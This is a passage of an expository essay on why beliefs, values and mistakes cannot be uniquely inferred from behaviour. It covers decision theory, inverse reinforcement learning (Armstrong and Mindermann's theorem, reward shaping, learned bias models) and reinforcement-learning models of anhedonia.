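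Richard Jeffrey's theory, on which Bradley built his models of preference change, does without basic outcomes. Every proposition divides into more specific ones, so its desirability always depends on further beliefs. This theory is more faithful to the swimmer, but it determines beliefs even less. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how much freedom remains, and Bolker (1967) restated the result in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. Set the zero of desirability at a proposition that is bound to be true and so brings no news. If probabilities p and desirabilities v fit her preferences, then so do

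p′(A) = p(A) × (1 + c × v(A)) and v′(A) = v(A) / (1 + c × v(A))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c × v(A) positive for every proposition A. One can also change the unit of desirability. When c is positive, the things she would welcome become more probable and less desirable.

Suppose a voter gives her candidate a 50% chance of winning and assigns a desirability of 1 to winning and −1 to losing. If c is 0.5, the chance of winning rises to 75%, the desirability of winning falls to 2/3 and that of losing falls to −2. The probability-weighted average is still zero. All her preferences stay the same as long as every proposition's original desirability is above −2. We can therefore describe her either as unsure of the result or as confident of a win and much more afraid of losing.

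As Broome explains, Jeffrey's theory is looser because it works with fewer preferences. Savage requires a person to compare every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including "fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads", although no coin could bring that about. Jeffrey uses only propositions with the probabilities she actually gives them. Her preferences still determine which of two equally desirable propositions she thinks more likely, because the formula multiplies both their probabilities by the same factor. And if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, c has to be zero and all the probabilities are unique. Broome admits that it isn't clear what a person's preferences would have to be like for that to be so.

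### Is the convention harmless?

An economist can reasonably reply that if we only want to predict how a person will bet, it doesn't matter much which beliefs and utilities we attribute to her. Every pair that fits her choices predicts the same choices, so we may as well use the simplest pair, the one with utilities that don't vary by state. As with the rain forecast, the pairs still predict the same choices after she learns something. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) makes the same point.

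Karni and Schmeidler offer a convention for someone whose utilities vary by state. They scale the utilities so that, at her present wealth, one extra unit of money is worth the same in every state. This preserves Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a cautious investor will put at least a little money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. But they warn that the resulting probabilities need not be her beliefs and can change when her wealth does. Suppose she always thinks illness and health equally likely, and that at wealth w an extra unit of money is worth 1/w to her in health and 1/√w in illness. When w is 1, the two values are equal and the convention gives illness a probability of 1/2. When w is 4, the values are 1/4 and 1/2, and the convention gives illness a probability of 2/3. The convention's probability of illness has risen because she is richer,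 although her beliefs have not changed.

The convention can also mislead people who need to know someone's actual beliefs. Baccelli imagines an outsider who consults a local expert about a foreign election. The expert expects one candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her afterwards. Her bets would make her look certain that he will lose. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, show that an employer who relies on the conventional probabilities and utilities may write an incentive contract that leads an employee to act against the employer's interest.

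When we ask what changed, the convention largely determines the answer. Suppose that in spring Mr. Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving the operation, and he would find money equally useful with or without her. Over the summer he hears nothing new about the operation, but he comes to feel that money would be only half as useful to him without her. In autumn he bets as he would if his values had stayed the same and he now gave her two chances in three. The theorist, who assumes at both dates that money is equally useful to him either way, reports that Smith has grown more confident. Mrs. Smith may go ahead with the operation because of that report, although only his feelings about life without her have changed. The opposite convention, which holds beliefs fixed, would be no better, because if real medical news changed his beliefs, the theorist would report a change in his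 values.

### Choices that lead to further choices

So far we have treated each choice separately, but many choices matter because of their later effects. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and expects to move to each next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A discount factor β between 0 and 1 measures how much she cares about the next period compared with this one. The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what she expects to follow if she keeps choosing well.

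In the softmax model, with rewards measured in units that make σ equal to 1,

log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

where π(a | s) is the probability that her policy gives to action a in state s. A policy therefore reveals only differences between Q-values. If she takes one of two actions 88% of the time, its Q-value is higher by 2, but the two values could be 2 and 0 or 102 and 100.

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in a problem with 10 states and 2 actions. There is one discount factor, 10 rewards (one for each state, with the other action's reward set to zero) and 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 probabilities of moving from state to state. That makes 211 unknowns, but the policy supplies only 10 numbers. Each set of ten probabilities has to add up to 1, so 20 of the 200 are determined by the others, which still leaves 191 unknowns.

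Most of those unknowns are beliefs, so one might expect the rewards to follow once we know the beliefs and the discount factor. They don't. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the next states she expects after taking action a. In effect, she gets an advance on the state she is heading for and pays it back when she arrives. The payments cancel along any path, except for the h(s) she pays in the state where she starts. Write V(s) for the value of being in state s. If the new value is V(s) − h(s), then the new Q-value is

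r(s, a) + β × E[h(s′)] − h(s) + β × E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

The terms in h(s′) cancel, leaving the old Q-value minus h(s), which is the same for every action in that state. The differences between Q-values therefore stay the same, and so does the policy. (Lowering every Q-value in a state by h(s) also lowers the value of the state by h(s), as the derivation assumed.) Computer scientists call this *potential-based reward shaping*, a name that Rawat and Rust trace to work by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999.

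Suppose a woman decides each evening whether to train, and she is fit the next day only if she does. A day of being fit is worth 10 to her, the effort of training is worth −3, and β is 1/2, which makes her very impatient but keeps the arithmetic short. Training is worth −3 + ½ × 10 = 2 more than resting, so she trains on 88% of days. If h is 10 when she is fit and 0 when she is not, the formula subtracts 10 from both actions on fit days and adds 5 to training on all days. The new values describe a woman who places no value on being fit and values training at 2 for its own sake. She also trains on 88% of days, whether she is fit or not.

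Now suppose both women become convinced that training does nothing for their fitness. For the woman who wanted to be fit, training now has a reward of −3, and she trains on 5% of days. The woman who enjoys training still trains on 88% of days. Their rewards were equivalent only under the old expectations, because the 5 that the formula added to training was the discounted value of the fitness the first woman expected from it. The second woman gets that 5 as enjoyment, so she still gets it when she no longer expects training to make her fitter. The same thing happens if training actually stops working and both women notice.

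Other predictions are the same for both women. If the gym starts charging a fee that lowers the reward of each visit by one unit, both drop to 73%. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new conditions hold for every reward function in the family, so econometricians can often forecast behavior without knowing which function is true.

When they need a single reward function, they often assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state, an assumption Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". Setting the reward for resting to zero on both fit and unfit days would imply that the woman loves training, even if she only wanted to be fit. The model would match her behavior perfectly, then mispredict what she did once she stopped believing that training would make her fit. A perfect match is easy to get, because one can always set the reward for each action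 to the logarithm of how often she takes it. The model then explains her behavior by assuming that she likes doing each thing as often as she does it, so every change in her behavior counts as a change in her values.

Econometricians commonly fill in the 200 unknown probabilities by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real chances. The assumption is reasonable for many markets, but it rules out one of the explanations we want to test. If an article has wrongly persuaded the woman that training works less well than it used to, an econometrician who assumes rational expectations has to conclude that her rewards changed.

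Policies observed at two different dates are each ambiguous in this way. If the woman trains on 88% of days in spring and 5% in autumn, at least three histories of her beliefs and values fit both figures exactly.

| What happened over the summer | Training in itself | A day of being fit | Does she think training makes her fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lost faith in training | −3 | 10 | Yes, then no |
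| She stopped caring about fitness | −3 | 10, then 0 | Yes |
| She stopped enjoying training | 2, then −3 | 0 | Yes |

Comparing the two dates removes the ambiguity if the same h applies at both. An analyst can guarantee this by assuming that neither the woman's beliefs nor her reward for resting has changed. He would then conclude that training has become 5 units less pleasant for her. But if she had in fact stopped caring about fitness, the worth of resting on a fit day would have fallen from 10 to 0. His assumption would then be false, and he could not discover this from her two policies.

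Steady behavior is no better evidence that values have stayed the same. Suppose the woman takes up training to get fit, gradually comes to enjoy it, and over the same years stops caring whether she is fit. If her enjoyment grows as fast as her desire to be fit fades, she trains on 88% of days throughout.

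## What if the person may also be making mistakes?

The stallholder and the woman deciding whether to train both choose well, given what they believe and want. Real people also forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so an observer who wants to learn their values has to know how well they pursue those values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann ask what the observer can learn if he knows nothing about this in advance.

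They divide a person into a reward function and a planner. Her reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. Her planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all her reasoning, false beliefs, biases and slips. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π, and a compatible pair is called a decomposition of the policy.

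Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task easier by assuming he already knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to each action. For simplicity, they also assume the person always takes the same action in a given state.

### Any values can fit any behavior

Suppose a man turns down cigarettes at home but accepts them at the pub. A natural explanation is that he wants to quit smoking but can't resist when his friends light up. The table lists that explanation first, then four others that produce the same behavior. The numbers are rewards.

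| Explanation | Home: abstain | Home: smoke | Pub: abstain | Pub: smoke | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit, gives in at the pub | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Follows his values at home, smokes at the pub regardless |
| The negative of that | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Goes against his values at home, smokes at the pub regardless |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Abstains at home and smokes at the pub, whatever he values |
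| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three rows degenerate, and one can build all three for any policy. The *indifferent planner* produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is, so it fits the man's behavior even if he values nothing. The *greedy planner* is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. The *anti-greedy planner* reverses the greedy one, and its rewards are reversed too, so it produces the same policy.

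The same trick works on any decomposition. The negative of a planner, written −p, treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R fit a policy, then −p and −R fit it as well, because −p(−R) = p(R). This gives the second row, which describes a man who wants to smoke everywhere but, at home, always does what he wants less.

The paper's first theorem has two parts. First, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses the indifferent planner, which produces the policy no matter what reward function it receives. So a person's behavior is compatible with any values. Second, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy. This is true by definition, but it will matter when we discuss changes over time.

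The greedy row looks sensible with only two states, since the man may just like smoking in company. But if we explained a person's whole life this way, we would have to conclude that they wanted to make all their typos and miss all the trains they missed.

If the observer knows that the planner is softmax, and also knows the person's beliefs and discount factor, the only ambiguity left is the function h from the last section, which adds and subtracts a value for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also sets this out. If the planner is unknown, the ambiguity is no longer limited to h.

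Researchers in IRL already knew of two other ambiguities, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from a classification by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. One is the choice of a zero point and a unit, which is harmless. The other disappears if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. If the agent may be irrational, watching her in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, because she may make different mistakes in each.

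### What can a wrong guess cost?

Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in the worst case, there is no safe way to help someone without knowing her values. They adapt a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which considers a robot that sees its rewards through a faulty sensor. The robot gets the highest possible reading when it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited the sensor. It could bake cakes instead, but if any fault is possible, the reading for cakes may be the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty reading with a person's policy, which they treat as a distorted sign of what she wants.

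The proof pairs every reward function with its reverse. Suppose a friend gives the smoker either a nicotine patch or a pack of cigarettes on each of ten days, and scores a point whenever the gift is what he wants. If she gives patches on eight days, she misses 2 points if he wants to quit and 8 if he wants to smoke. These always add up to 10 however she divides the days, so the larger is at least 5.

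More generally, let M be the best total anyone could achieve under some reward function, m the worst, and G the friend's own total. Her *regret*, how far she falls short of the best total, is M − G. If the true reward function is the reverse of this one, the best and worst plans swap places and her regret is G − m. She can't adapt her plan to the case she is in, because the evidence is the same in both. The two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of someone who followed the worst plan, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Everitt and colleagues apply this to the reward function with the largest gap between M and m, and conclude that every plan has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum.

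*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which half the attainable value is also the best an agent can do. The agent can be in either of two states, one worth 1 and the other 0, but it doesn't know which is which, so it can do no better than alternate between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the possible regret as near-maximal in their introduction, but their theorem guarantees only half the maximum, and only in the worst case. A friend who thinks it 95% likely that the smoker wants to quit can give him patches every day and expect to lose half a point out of ten. But she can't get that 95% from his behavior unless she assumes something about his planner.

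### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Occam's razor is the rule that we should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, and a scientist will usually draw the smoothest. We might hope that the rule also excludes the indifferent planner, which looks contrived.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. This length depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, but depending on the pair, that amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the smoker is the single symbol 0.

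They therefore consider only languages in which short programs can carry out basic steps such as applying a planner to a reward function, picking the action with the highest number, negating both parts of a pair, and rewriting a policy as an indifferent planner or as a reward function. By combining these steps, a program can convert any compatible pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own negative. A language is *c-reasonable* if no such conversion adds more than c bits to the length of the shortest program.

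In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair (their Proposition 7). The program for the simplest compatible pair produces a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. If the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 200, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits. By Proposition 8, any compatible pair and its negative differ in length by at most c bits, since each can be converted into the other.

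Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower when its planner has to look up the policy once for every available action, but it and the remaining pair can match the indifferent pair's speed if planners may read the code of a reward function. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favors the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest would still meet the requirement.

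### Is the sensible explanation really the complicated one?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both propositions, but neither shows that Occam's razor will mislead us about the smoker, because the sensible explanation might still be the simplest. They conjecture that it is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They don't try to prove this, partly because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely, and a definition would probably solve the whole problem. Their own word is "reasonable", which they use to mean "compatible with human judgements about rationality".

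They give three arguments. First, an account of someone's mistakes must be very detailed. In one experiment on anchoring, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people judge the same behavior differently. American and Indian subjects explained it in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in a famous gambling puzzle were rational, the people they asked disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two people can know the same behavior and divide it differently into values and mistakes, the division must contain information that the behavior doesn't. Third, people have long looked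 for a simple way to infer values from behavior and haven't found one.

A critic can answer that this shows only that the sensible explanation is complex. Human behavior is complex too, so we still need to know whether some other program generates the same behavior in fewer bits. Extra information also doesn't always make a description longer. Many rules fit a finite list of square numbers, so a rule contains information that the list doesn't, yet "the squares up to a trillion" is much shorter than the list. Similarly, the shortest program that generates everything the smoker would do might simulate a man who wants to quit and has weak self-control. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that simulation plus some extra code, so they would be slightly longer.

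Even a slight difference in complexity could be enough to strongly favor the simpler explanation. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

I think the conjecture is plausible but much less certain than the propositions. Even if a simulation of the man's brain is the shortest way to generate his behavior, a program that outputs a planner and a reward function must also mark which parts of the simulation count as his values. Marking none of them, as the indifferent planner does, takes very few bits, and marking the right ones probably takes more, unless brains divide neatly into values and everything else. We can't settle this by calculation, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

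The critic's answer is weakest against the negative of the sensible pair. A program that picks the lowest number doesn't need to be longer than one that picks the highest, and engineers often describe goals as quantities to minimize. If one of the two pairs is a few bits shorter, the difference probably comes from a convention about signs in the programming language, and no further observation of the man could correct it. One could reply that the pairs describe the same man, because what someone wants is whatever he tends to bring about. That view is reasonable, but it is an additional assumption about how people's values relate to what they do, and it doesn't follow from a preference for simplicity.

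The critic also argues that this reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. One could instead say that the initial conditions were a void and that the "laws" are a list of everything that happens afterwards. The critic asks why Occam's razor can't rule out such theories in psychology if it can rule them out in physics.

Some people doubt that Occam's razor protects anything. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. It discusses Sterkenburg's defense of the razor, which draws on statistical learning theory and doesn't rely on that belief. But that theory is about learning to predict, and every compatible pair predicts the smoker's behavior perfectly.

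As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, if two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, it matters little which is right, because we can use either to predict. The two readings of the smoker also make the same predictions, but it matters which is right, because one is a reason to give him patches and the other a reason to give him cigarettes.

### The same problem at two dates

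Armstrong and Mindermann consider a single policy. They don't derive what follows for a change of behavior, but doing so takes only a few steps. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies before and after the change. Suppose the smoker abstains at home and smokes at the pub in spring, but smokes in both places by autumn.

We can always explain the change in his behavior while holding his values fixed. For any reward function R, the first half of the theorem guarantees that some planner turns R into π₁ and another turns R into π₂. Perhaps he wanted to quit all along, and his self-control has now failed at home too.

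We can also hold the planner fixed, as long as it can produce both policies. The planner in the first row of the table follows his values at home, so it explains the autumn behavior if he has come to value smoking there. It couldn't have explained his giving up cigarettes at the pub, because it has him smoke there whatever he values. The greedy planner can produce any policy, so if we hold it fixed, we can attribute every change to values.

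If his behavior changed and his planner didn't, his values must have changed. But unless we know which planner he has, they could have changed from anything to anything else, because for any two different reward functions, we can define a planner that turns the first into π₁ and the second into π₂.

Preferring the explanation on which the man's values changed least leads us to say that he wanted nothing in spring and wants nothing now. If we measure the change by the largest difference between the two reward functions for any action in any state, the smallest possible change is zero. Every explanation with fixed values achieves this, including two indifferent planners with a reward of zero at both dates. If we break the tie by simplicity, the indifferent planners are again within a small constant of the simplest explanation, by the argument for Proposition 7. Also requiring the planner to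 stay the same doesn't help much, because a planner can respond to a difference in rewards of one millionth by switching from π₁ to π₂.

Negation is a problem here too. Suppose the planner stayed the same and, at home, the rewards for abstaining and smoking went from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, a change of one unit each. If we instead reverse the planner and all the rewards, they go from −1 and 0 to 0 and −1, which is also a change of one unit each. On the first account, he has come to want to smoke at home. On the second, he has come to want to quit, but at both dates he does the opposite of what he wants there. We therefore can't determine the direction in which his values changed from the size of the change alone.

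If we also count changes in the planner and look for the explanation with the smallest total change, we have to decide how large a lapse of self-control is equivalent to a given change in values. The two policies don't determine the answer.

### Why do people mostly agree about one another?

In everyday life we often say whether someone has changed his mind or lost his nerve, and other people often agree with us. Armstrong and Mindermann say we can do this, despite the theorem, because people share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We can't have learned these assumptions purely by watching behavior, since the theorem applies to human observers too. In an appendix, they suggest, for example, that the steps by which someone reaches a decision could be evidence of what she wants.

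Agreement shows that people share such assumptions, but it isn't independent evidence that the assumptions are correct, because observers with the same wrong assumptions would agree just as much. They would also have trouble discovering the error, since behavior would never contradict their assumptions.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* builds some of these assumptions into a model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman allow an agent to depart from good planning in only a few ways. It may have false beliefs, choose with softmax noise, and discount the future hyperbolically, so that an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4 today and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, it takes the $100 instead, because the $100 is now worth 100 and the $110 only 55.

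The agents walk around a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice heads for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Her route is a poor plan whichever place she prefers. If she wanted donuts, an identical store was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have walked on. The model can explain her route as that of someone who prefers the cafe but is *naive*, meaning that she doesn't foresee her own temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

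The model starts by treating all values of each unknown, within set limits, as equally likely. It then infers which combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise best explain the route. In one test, an agent goes to the donut store twice and the cafe once. The model still gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, because temptation can explain the donut visits. A version without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe.

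That is close to the model's figure, but it also means the people were almost evenly split. They agreed more when they had more evidence. In another experiment, 120 subjects knew that the agent had accurate information and had already seen it choose the cafe twice. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

The model's normative assumption is its list of permitted mistakes: false beliefs, discounting and noise. It treats anything these can't explain as a preference. It never selects the indifferent planner because that explanation isn't on the list. The list is sensible, but Evans and colleagues check the model's results against human judgment, so the test shows that the model's assumptions match people's, not that they are true. They say that finding another standard is a priority.

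Even with such a short list, a change in behavior can remain ambiguous. If the smoker starts smoking at home, he may care less about his health, which is a change of values. Or his k may have risen so that he gives tomorrow's health less weight, which this model treats as a change in how well he pursues his values.

### Can the mistakes be learned from data?

Any list of biases will leave some out, and an incorrect list can lead an observer to misjudge what a person values. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who doesn't know that people underestimate how long tasks take might conclude that she enjoys working through the night. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner, the model of how a person chooses actions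 to reach their goals, from behavior instead of choosing it in advance.

They knew that this was impossible without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the situations, or that the person is close to optimal. Their first algorithm uses the known rewards to train a neural network to imitate the planner, then uses the network to infer the rewards in the remaining situations. Their second algorithm, which has no known rewards, first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behavior.

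They tested both algorithms on simulated agents in small mazes. Some agents were optimal and others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or time-inconsistent, and each type also had a noisy version. The score was the share of the available reward that a good planner would collect using the inferred rewards. On average, the first algorithm scored 90% and the second about 86%. The same network scored 80% when they assumed softmax choice and 67% when they assumed optimal choice, so learning the agents' mistakes helped.

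The network was only an approximate planner, however. For an optimal agent, the learned planners scored about 87%, while an exact model of optimal planning scored 98%. But the exact model scored only 9% on the noisy version of the same agent, which shows that it can fail badly when its assumption of optimal planning is wrong.

Without the initial training on optimal agents, the second algorithm's average score fell to about 3%, but it predicted the agents' moves in new mazes better. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72% of moves, against 64% with the initial training. The exact model of optimal planning, which had recovered 98% of the reward, predicted only 26% of moves, partly because several moves were often equally good. So the method that predicted behavior best had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. The theorem would lead us to expect this, although these were simple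 simulated agents and not people.

Other work replaces a full theory of mistakes with a single number for how rational someone is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found that overestimating this number can be very harmful, and that fitting it to data helps even when people are systematically biased. This approach assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the anti-greedy planner.

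Mistakes can even help an observer who knows which mistakes the person makes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole no matter where the rewards are, so her route reveals little about the rewards. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so her route reveals more.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent reply to the theorem. It drops the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, using many examples of behavior paired with the reward function behind it. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, the network will do as well as the behavior allows, however strange the behavior is. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, it came close to the maximum score for every type of agent.

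They also tried it on a simulated robot arm. Some demonstrations reached towards a point that was systematically wrong, in the most extreme case the mirror image of the real goal. That case is close to the negative planner, and someone who only watched the arm would get the goal backwards. The network inferred the goal accurately because its training examples had shown how the arm's movements related to its goals. In a harder task, the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the destination. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

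This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, since the known rewards are the kind of information they say behavior can't provide. In a simulator, the researchers can look the rewards up. When the training examples come from people, someone has to decide what those people wanted. Schwarzer and colleagues regard estimating rewards from other signals, such as stated preferences or facial expressions, as an open problem.

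Their method also requires the relation between rewards and behavior to stay the same after training. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a person plans the same way in similar situations. If the person may have changed, this assumption rules out one explanation in advance, that he has the same values but now acts on them differently. Suppose a network learned in spring how the smoker's values show in his behavior, and his self-control at home then failed. In autumn, the network could easily infer that he no longer wanted to quit.

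## How do models of learning explain a change in behavior?

Psychologists can remove some of the uncertainty about a person's beliefs by controlling what she can learn. They sit her in front of two slot machines she has never seen and record which one she plays and whether it pays. All her evidence about the machines comes from the experiment, so an observer who knows how she learns can work out what she expects from each.

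The usual model of her learning descends from one that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Computer scientists use a more general form, Q-learning, to train programs by reward. For each machine the player keeps a number Q, the reward she expects from it. After each play, she updates the Q of the machine she played:

new Q = Q + α × (ρr − Q)

The variable r is 1 if the machine paid and 0 if it didn't. The *reward sensitivity* ρ is how much a payout is worth to her. The *prediction error* ρr − Q is the gap between what she got and what she expected. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap she adds to her expectation. If α is 1, her expectation depends only on the last outcome, and if α is small, it averages over many outcomes.

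She then chooses by softmax, playing the left machine with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q_left − Q_right)))

The *inverse temperature* β plays the same role as 0.693 in the commuter example. Psychologists usually take ρ to measure how much she cares about reward, β how consistently she acts on her expectations, and α how quickly experience changes those expectations.

Suppose α is 0.5, ρ is 2, β is 1.5, and she starts out expecting nothing from either machine.

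| Play | Q left | Q right | Chance of playing left | She plays | Pays? | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | Left | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 82% | Left | No | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 68% | Right | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 32% | Right | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18% | Right | No | −1.5 |

Her first win is 2 more than she expected, and she adds half of that difference to her expectation, so the left machine's Q rises to 1. On the third play she tries the right machine although she expects less from it. Under the model, she had a 32% chance of doing this. After the fifth play the right machine's Q falls to 0.75, and her chance of playing left goes back up to 41%. Her behavior has changed on every play, although ρ, β and α have stayed the same and only her expectations have changed.

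### Caring less and choosing carelessly look the same

A second player has the same learning rate, but a payout is worth half as much to her (ρ = 1) and her choices are twice as sensitive to differences in Q-value (β = 3). If she makes the same choices and gets the same payouts as the first player, all her Q-values are half of his or hers. The softmax formula multiplies the differences between her Q-values by 3 instead of 1.5, so every percentage in the table stays the same.

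This works for any sequence of plays. Let m be a player's running estimate of how often a machine pays. It starts at 0 and changes by the rule m + α(r − m), which doesn't contain ρ. If Q equals ρm before a play, then after it

Q + α(ρr − Q) = ρm + α(ρr − ρm) = ρ × [m + α(r − m)]

so Q still equals ρ times the new m. Both start at zero, so Q equals ρm throughout, and the number that determines her choice is

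β × (Q_left − Q_right) = βρ × (m_left − m_right)

The formula separates the player's beliefs, the two m's, from everything else, and an observer who knows α can calculate them from her wins and losses. But β and ρ appear only as a product, so he can't tell a player who has stopped caring about money from one who cares as much as ever but has become careless.

If she starts out expecting something, the two players still make the same choices as long as their starting expectations are scaled in proportion to ρ. For example, a player with ρ = 2, β = 1.5 and a starting Q of 1 makes the same choices as one with ρ = 1, β = 3 and a starting Q of 0.5. To separate ρ from β, the observer would have to know her starting expectation in advance, on the scale of her own values, and it couldn't be zero.

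The proof also assumes that ρ and β stay fixed while he watches. Suppose the left machine pays 75% of the time, the right one never pays, α is 0.1, and the first player's Q for the left machine has settled at about 1.5. She plays it 90% of the time. If β suddenly halves, her chance of choosing left drops to 75% on the next play. If ρ halves instead, her chance of choosing left is still 90% at first, because she learned her Q-values from earlier payouts, which she valued more. That chance falls to about 82% after ten more plays on the left machine and reaches 75% only later.

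In this model, an observer could sometimes detect a change of values, but only if he was watching when it happened. If he sees one session in spring and another in autumn, with new machines each time, he can again infer only the product. A real person, though, might not need any new payouts to notice that she no longer wants the money. Animals in some experiments stop working for a food as soon as they stop wanting it, without having to earn it again.

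### Does depression dull reward or slow learning?

The learning rate, α, is easier to separate from reward sensitivity, ρ, given enough plays. If a new player plays the left machine every time, her average Q after 10 plays is 0.98. It would be 0.49 if ρwere half as large and 0.60 if α were half as large, so the two changes have similar effects at that point. After 60 plays, her average Q is 1.50, compared with 0.75 for the smaller ρ and 1.43 for the smaller α. Q nearly catches up when α is halved, but stays half as large when ρ is halved, however long she plays.

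*Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) used this difference to study anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure that is one of the main symptoms of depression. People with anhedonia respond less to rewards in many experiments. They might value rewards less or learn less from them, and these two problems would probably need different treatments.

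In the task, a cartoon face appears on a screen, and a mouth either 13 or 11.5 millimeters long flashes for a tenth of a second. The participant presses one key for the long mouth and another for the short one. Correct answers for one length earn a reward 75% of the time and correct answers for the other 30%, but participants aren't told this. Since they often can't be sure which mouth they saw, they earn more rewards by favoring the key that is rewarded more often, and most people gradually do. A weaker preference for that key could come from a lower ρ or a lower α.

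Huys and colleagues fitted learning models to 392 sessions by 313 people from six earlier data sets. Among the 255 who had filled in all the questionnaires, those with more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity (p = 0.005 after correction for eight comparisons), but anhedonia was not significantly related to the learning rate. A low dose of pramipexole, a drug thought to weaken the bursts of dopamine that signal prediction errors, seemed to lower mainly the learning rate, although that result comes from a single experiment with 24 people.

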